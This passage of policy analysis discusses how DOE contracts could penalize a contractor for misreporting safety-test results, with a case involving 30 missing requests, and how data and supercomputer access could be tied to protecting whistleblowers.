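The minimum fee cut for misreporting a safety test is the most useful term for a case like Doyle's, because fines and the existing fee clause probably would not cover it. A contracting officer would need to know what counts as misreporting, so the contract could require the contractor to keep every test result, report how many it excluded and explain why. DOE could then establish from the records that Doyle's 30 missing requests were a breach, without first deciding why he lost his job.

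Agreements that involve no federal payment need a different approach, because DOE can't refuse to reimburse legal bills or cut a fee. It could instead make access to its data and supercomputers conditional on a promise not to punish employees who report problems to the government, and let those employees enforce the promise themselves. Some companies would probably refuse, and DOE might not insist, given Wright's preference for quick business deals.
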